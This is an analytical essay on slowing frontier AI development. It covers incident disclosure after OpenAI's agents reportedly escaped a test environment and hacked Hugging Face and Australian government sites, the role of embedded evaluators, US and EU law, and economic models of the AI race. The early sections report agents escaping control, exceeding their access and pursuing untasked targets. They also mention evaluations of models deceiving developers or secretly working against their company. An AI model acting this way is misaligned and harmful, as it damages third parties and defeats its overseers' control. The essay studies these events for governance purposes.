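In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) confirms the date of OpenAI's announcement.

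OpenAI took much longer to understand its own agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN panel's brief, report that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A strict disclosure deadline would not have shortened those two months, because OpenAI could not have reported what it did not yet understand.

Outside investigators then had only two days on site, later extended to six, to check the company's account, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

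The other case involved Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on the sites in June, according to a complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the case among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face revelations, so the disclosure came at least three weeks after the event. The public might have waited longer, or never heard, if the more dramatic Hugging Face case had not drawn attention to the company.

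OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the same complaint. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report either incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition of loss of control requires a death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability rather than their honesty, so the state could argue that the deception provision applied. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to an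 office in California, not to Australia. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

### Evaluators on the model of bank supervision

Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. They can read internal records and question staff without waiting for a scandal. Anthropic gave researchers from METR a similar position in October and itself compared their role to that of bank examiners, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

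Bank examiners are backed by regulators that can restrict a bank's growth. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it fixed its governance and risk controls. For more than seven years, the bank could keep serving customers but could not expand, which is roughly what pacing would mean for an AI lab. METR can publish a critical report about a lab, but no agency backs it with the power to impose a similar cap.

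In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

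Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, while those in the lowest study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

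Even good access is of limited use to a small team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Large banks get rotating teams of examiners.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. ITPro quotes the company as promising "deep access", including source code and training data where an assessment needs them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

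- Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in a single large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR's own proposal.
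- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot tell the public what it finds about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Unlike OpenAI employees, who can read the company's internal messages and talk to almost anyone, the assessors can't read its Slack channels, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He still thinks the work is worth having, and the researchers are well placed to find technical failures. But for an overseer who wants to know how fast OpenAI is improving its models, four narrow studies are a poor substitute for a stay like the one that let METR estimate Anthropic's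 acceleration.

Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a researcher who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may say less to an evaluator than the agreement allows.

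### Who may order a halt

A government that learned of a dangerous model could try to intervene at several points, from chip sales to the model's release. The table shows who could order a halt at each point.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The Commerce Department can block exports, but not ordinary sales to American labs |
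| Start of training | Nobody; the developer notifies the Commission | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody has clear authority; the president could try emergency powers |
| Internal use | Nobody, if the use is purely internal | Nobody; the developer sends risk summaries | Nobody | Nobody has clear authority; the president could try emergency powers |
| Release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Nobody; the developer publishes a report | Nobody | Nobody; federal review is voluntary |

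The European Commission has the strongest power in the table. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can demand documents, examine the model and finally order the company to withdraw it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the year to September is about $1 billion.

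The EU's AI Act excludes research and development done before a model goes on the market, and one of its recitals says the rules for general-purpose AI models should usually not apply to purely internal use. An American lab that lost access to the European market could therefore keep training models, though it might choose not to build one it could not sell there.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

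SB 53 relies on disclosure, except for one provision that can affect the pace of development. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. If the framework says the company will pause training when its safeguards are inadequate, the pause becomes a legal duty. The company can avoid that duty by rewriting the framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause.

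New York's law is similar. It will create a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that moved the law towards California's disclosure-based approach.

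Another California bill, SB 813, would instead have let state-approved private organisations certify models whose developers volunteered for inspection, in the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. A certifier could have refused to certify a model, but it could not have stopped a developer from training one without certification.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, particularly for hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator.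 A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also names no government auditor or common method of testing, so each company can hire its own evaluator and agree with that evaluator on the questions. That may explain why OpenAI now links its outside assessments to the Accord. Four narrow studies plausibly satisfy a promise of independent evaluation, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

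The Accord also leaves each lab free to develop as fast as it likes. Gan applied his model of the AI race to it and found that audits alone would not slow the labs, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could make development safer at the same speed, but in his illustrative scenario, even requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. A common limit on research would reduce it to 4%. These figures depend on a starting risk that Gan took from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than any single number.

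In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, Trump administration officials discussed requiring government clearance before release, and one of Trump's economic advisers compared the idea to drug approval, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump then cancelled a signing ceremony because he did not want to endanger the American lead. The order he signed in June made federal review voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. It gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in a draft, according to PPC Land.

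A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue a company that deceives the public, and a lab that advertised audits it never allowed would give them a case. This makes it risky for companies to lie about safety, but it also gives them a reason to promise as little as possible.

### Could the president order a slowdown at once?

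In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and other members of the AI Futures Project (2026) argue that Washington could impose pacing on American labs right away, with little preparation. Their simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government might enforce it by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers.

A limit on how capable AI models may be would probably be practical to enforce, because only a handful of companies would have to comply and inspectors could concentrate on their largest data centres. But no federal statute gives the president the authority to set such a limit.

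The best candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is a facility, that agents that break into outside systems threaten infrastructure, and that the president may therefore reserve the labs' chips for customers. Reserving them this way would come close to what Lifland and colleagues propose.

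The labs would have good legal arguments against an order to hold back a product under the Defense Production Act. Presidents have generally used the Act to obtain more of something, such as ventilators during the pandemic. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The government is on firmer legal ground when it uses the Act to gather information from industry, which is how Biden justified his reporting rule, so a president could probably use it to monitor the labs more easily than to restrain them.

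Presidents could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which they use for sanctions. It allows them to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, after they declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Such emergencies can last for years. The White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023) notified Congress of new steps under an emergency over malicious hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. The act could support limits on foreign customers who rent American chips. It is a poor fit for an American company that trains a model in Texas, even one with some foreign shareholders, because the danger comes from the company's own work.

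Courts have recently read such powers narrowly. In 2022, the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance. In February 2026, it held that the 1977 Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs, although the text lets him "regulate" imports. A limit on the country's fastest-growing industry would face the same objection. The companies might also argue that the limit violated their freedom of speech or took their property without compensation, but they might well win without those arguments.

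The closest precedent is President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War, which he justified by the need for weapons. The mills' owners sued, a judge ruled for them within three weeks, and the Supreme Court agreed 55 days after Truman's order. In Gan's scenario, a 55-day halt to capability research at the start would delay the most advanced AI by about three weeks.

Such an order might last longer if nobody challenged it. The steel companies wanted their mills back, but several heads of AI labs say they want a common rule and might comply gladly. A challenge would then have to come from someone else with something to lose, such as a chip supplier or a rival that wanted to keep going. The claim by Lifland and colleagues is therefore strongest when both the president and the labs support the order. Trump has opposed a slowdown, so the president's support is missing for now.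 A short act of Congress would remove most of the legal doubt, but he could veto it.

### Lawsuits

A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take care before anything happens. American courts often express the standard of care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could have expected to prevent:

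B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss if things go wrong, and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss.

Suppose that a month's delay would cost a lab $10 billion and reduce the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so a careful lab would wait. But a lab worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, however large the disaster. For its owners, the delay would prevent only $5 billion of expected losses, which is less than it would cost, so they would rather go ahead. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem arises whenever a disaster would do far more damage than the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986, and it is most serious for the disasters that worry people who want a slower pace.

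Liability also acts late, because people usually have to be hurt before they can sue, and then have to prove which model and which mistake caused the harm. Developing AI faster adds little to a lab's legal costs if the resulting danger stays inside its own data centres.

Most current lawsuits concern chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a June suit accusing OpenAI of negligence and selling a defective product. The Associated Press counts at least eight states with cases about children's safety, dangerous medical advice and similar harms. If the states win, OpenAI will have to make ChatGPT safer for its users, which it could do without slowing work on the next model.

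California's suit over the Hugging Face attack differs because it is about research. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets courts stop conduct that endangers a whole community. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

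The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would together owe only $400,000. It could count far more, for example one for every user who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

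An injunction would matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. If a judge ordered OpenAI to suspend risky tests until it met those requirements, a state court would be regulating a lab's internal research, which no American statute in the table allows an official to do.

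Courts differ on how far public nuisance reaches. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to an opioid maker. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which would make it easier for the state to argue in any later case that a second attack was foreseeable.

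Legislators could weaken this pressure by protecting companies that follow the rules. SB 813, as introduced, would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. Amodei opposes this kind of protection. He argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a lab that complies with AI legislation should still be liable when it fails to take reasonable care.

### Federal bills and the fight over state law

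The federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into replacing them. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). That December, Trump tried again with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that politicians from both parties questioned the order's legal basis. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order "can't block states". By May 2026, the Justice Department had set up a team of lawyers to challenge state laws, but the Commerce Department had not finished reviewing them, according to National Law Review.

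An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because preemption comes from Congress or from rules Congress has authorised. Companies can also challenge state laws in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a challenge to a California law that makes developers disclose what data they trained on. xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally destroyed its trade secrets. Labs could raise a similar objection to any rule that made them publish details of their research progress.

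The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Large developers would have to publish safety plans and, every six months, hire licensed auditors and give them full access to records, staff and systems. CAISI would oversee the auditors and developers and receive $300 million over three years. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

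The draft would give outsiders a much better view than the Accord does, because the auditors' access would be a legal right. Its effect on pace is less clear. A lab that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year, which is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September. A company might reasonably pay that to stay ahead of its rivals.

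Since the midterms, members of Congress have announced more investigations than legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) describes plans for subpoenas and a dispute over whether a special committee should handle AI. The most concrete effort it reports is a bipartisan push to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end defence bill. In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that calls for audits and embedded evaluators, but no member of Congress has to introduce it as a bill. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

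States may act first. Illinois legislators have taken up a frontier safety bill, SB 315, and Lau, Frame and colleagues count six more states where Democrats will control the whole government. In Washington, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapses in January, so the Obernolte–Trahan proposal would have to start again.

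## Why do companies that want a slower pace keep going?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. The exchange suggests that each firm would like to slow down if the others do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why a joint slowdown should be hard to arrange.

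### The September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had pursued targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

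He also explained why he had not asked for this before. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one that does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

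Altman replied the same day that he agreed, and he promised evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

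Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's only concrete promise concerned evaluators, and Musk made none. The article also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, while xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. One could therefore dismiss the replies as insincere, but several economic models show that the leaders could all have been sincere and still have kept going.

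### Two kinds of standoff

In July, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would be better off if they all slowed down. Trust doesn't help, because a lab certain that its rivals would slow down would have even more reason to overtake them.

Hassabis's answer at Davos describes a different game, called an assurance game. Each lab does best by matching what the other does, so either restraint or racing can last once it has begun. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the usual label. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the level of danger determines which game the labs are in. A firm develops regardless of what its rival does when the danger is small compared with the profits from a better model, but when the danger is large, it prefers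 to stop if and only if its rival stops.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a related model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with two players, one of whom may be ahead. In the model's scenarios, both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

Formal models of the AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins unless its AI causes a disaster. Extra teams tend to make disaster more likely. Better information about one another's progress does too, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But each team chooses only once, so no team can respond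 to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

### What a lab gains from one month's head start

Gan tries to measure how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. In his model, each lab moves along the capability scale described earlier and chooses a constant share of its compute to spend on capability research.

The danger along the way comes partly from using a model of a given ability and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both. In Gan's scenario, a year of research cuts the danger at every later ability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but it also adds months of exposure to dangerous models. Gan calls the net benefit of a lab arriving one month later the value of a month, V. It is measured as the reduction in total hazard, which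 is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole journey.

A lab's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

where

- H is the industry's total hazard, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. Each of the N labs contributes one Nth of H when they all go at the same speed.
- T is the month in which the lab arrives, and r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later income worth less.
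- B is what every surviving lab is worth, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early.

Suppose one of several equally fast labs speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. Its payoff rises by a fraction r because the income comes earlier, and by κπ(N − 1)/N because its odds of the prize improve, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Against this, the lab counts only V/N in extra hazard, because its own research carries only one Nth of the danger. It keeps speeding up until the two sides balance, which happens when

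V = Nr + κπ(N − 1)

A common rule moves every lab at once. Nobody's odds of the prize change, and the labs together bear all the extra hazard, so the rule that maximises their joint payoff stops at

V = r

Gan assumes three labs, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. With these values, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. In the main scenario, V is higher when the labs move faster, so the higher threshold leads to a faster race.

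| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Time to arrive | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs still compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| The prize ignores speed, but each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
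| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's 3.1% into his equation for the arrival date. The other figures are his own. The change from 18 months to 69 greatly understates how drastic the common rule is. The rule cuts the research share to about one eight-hundredth of its racing level, which is close to a halt. The labs still arrive within six years only because their stock of chips keeps doubling. The rule is the best one for the labs' owners, since it ignores both what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

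### The prize or the shared danger?

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan first makes the prize independent of speed, that gap shrinks by 63 points, so the contest appears to explain 91% of it. If he instead first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap for the contest to explain. The average of the two shares is 65%.

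The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any private gain, including a better chance of winning the prize. The table shows that either force alone supports little research.

The split also depends on how much danger Gan assumes. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the gap is much smaller and the contest explains 69% or 20% of it, or 44% on average, so the shared danger matters slightly more than the contest. Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI goes very badly is closer to this case, although it isn't an estimate for Gan's scenario.

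### More labs, full openness and one careful lab

More labs make the race faster. With each new one, every lab weighs a smaller share of the danger in its decisions and has one more rival to take the prize from. In Gan's scenario, two labs use 11% of their compute for research and arrive in about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four labs use 95%, all but the 5% Gan reserves for safety, and arrive in under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Gan assumes here that an extra lab adds no danger if the share of compute used for research stays the same. When he instead assumes that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may do less research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

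Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and less into safety. They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

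In both models, mergers could slow the race, which is uncomfortable for anyone who also worries about the power of a few companies. Gan finds another way to slow it, at least in theory. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead and win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would face all the danger it added. Labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

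In practice, publication would fall short of this. A lab that delayed publishing would keep its head start during the delay, and a lab that kept some findings private could still use them to get ahead. Foreign rivals would also read the papers. A lab that published its findings alone would mostly help its competitors. Openness slows the race only if everyone practises it, so it needs an agreement, just as a speed limit does.

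One lab's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would. If a single lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That fall is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The rivals slow down because the careful lab's restraint improves their odds of winning the prize, and a lab that already expects to win has less to gain from more speed. This depends on the prize being large, since rivals competing for a small one can respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

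A joint pledge would not hold in Gan's model either. If the other two labs kept to the common pace, a lab that broke its promise would gain about 2.75% in payoff for each month it saved and count only 0.08% in added hazard against that gain.

The White House Accord does not remove this temptation, and neither would a law making its audits compulsory. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racing labs would put the remaining 75% into research, up from 50%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would again speed up, cancelling 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

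### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% risk, the number of companies and the 18 months all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then chose κ to make his labs do so. Because he set the prize's strength to match the assumed speed, the model cannot confirm that the prize drives real labs. He does show that discounting and shared danger are too weak to explain such a fast race if the danger is as great as he assumes.

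If the journey takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes labs settle on a 50% research share. A shorter journey packs the same danger into fewer months, so a lab that hurries through avoids more exposure and the value of a month falls. With a nine-month journey, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as it could. A journey this short is a real possibility, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. Labs in a short race still move fast, however. If Gan keeps κ at its original value, they spend 95% of their compute on research in a 9- or 12-month race.

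The model also stops fitting when the assumed risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience and shared danger alone then push labs past 50%, so the contest isn't needed as an explanation. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%. Those researchers weren't asked about a full-speed race, so their estimates for one might be higher, but many experts may still believe the risk is too low for the model to fit.

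All of this assumes that safety research would make progress in the extra time. If it made none, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Amodei made the same point when he said a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. Real labs can change course when a rival does, which makes voluntary restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm does not get ahead of safety. If it does, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits.

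A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If two level firms keep pace with safety forever, then for each dollar of current profit each firm is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

where r is again the discount rate. If both race forever, each is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

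Keeping pace is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, racing is so profitable that no promise to keep pace can last. Once λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the danger is so great that a firm would slow down even if its rival never did. Between the two levels, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms that slow to its pace give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs race harder when safety research becomes more productive.

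The middle range best fits what the labs' leaders say. There, both firms would be better off keeping pace with each other, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but that is enough for a profit-maximising firm to decide against slowing.

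Hidden models make this harder. If a lab can keep its best model secret for a time L, it can promise restraint, race until the others notice, and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). In the middle range, as long as the danger never rises above the upper limit, mutual restraint can survive only if this delay is no longer than a certain maximum. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but only if what they learn reaches the rivals. METR's report gave OpenAI a rough idea of how fast Anthropic was moving, but it came out afterwards and with much of the evidence removed.

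Monitoring can also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects the other may be the type that never stops. If detection is fast, a firm can safely continue until it sees its rival stop, but if both firms do this, neither stops first. When firms trust each other moderately, better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, although even better monitoring restores it. When trust is low, they race until disaster, however much each would like to stop.

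The modeled firms care only about profit. A chief executive who also cares that a disaster would kill people outside the company has more reason to slow down, so real restraint may be easier than the equations suggest. On the other hand, both papers model only two firms, which are equally informed and agree about the danger. The actual race has more companies, and Zuckerberg's reply suggests that their leaders disagree about the risk.

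### Can labs compete on safety?

Amodei's answer to the race is to change what companies compete for, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic tries to prove that a careful company can succeed commercially, which makes the others copy its good practices. In his second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

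The embedded evaluators are good evidence for his view, since Altman matched the promise within hours and no law required it. They also show the limits of his view, because the arrangement OpenAI later announced was narrower than Anthropic's and neither restricts speed. Labs can compete over practices that recruits and customers notice and that take little time. But customers pay for more capable models, so a lab that competed by being slower would give up what they pay for.

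Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the capability race for its example to influence other companies, which encourages them to race too. He considers its safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the example it sets is worth the added racing. He also argues that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead, and the delays described earlier partly support him. But those delays can't show that Anthropic has slowed the whole industry, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have gone without it.

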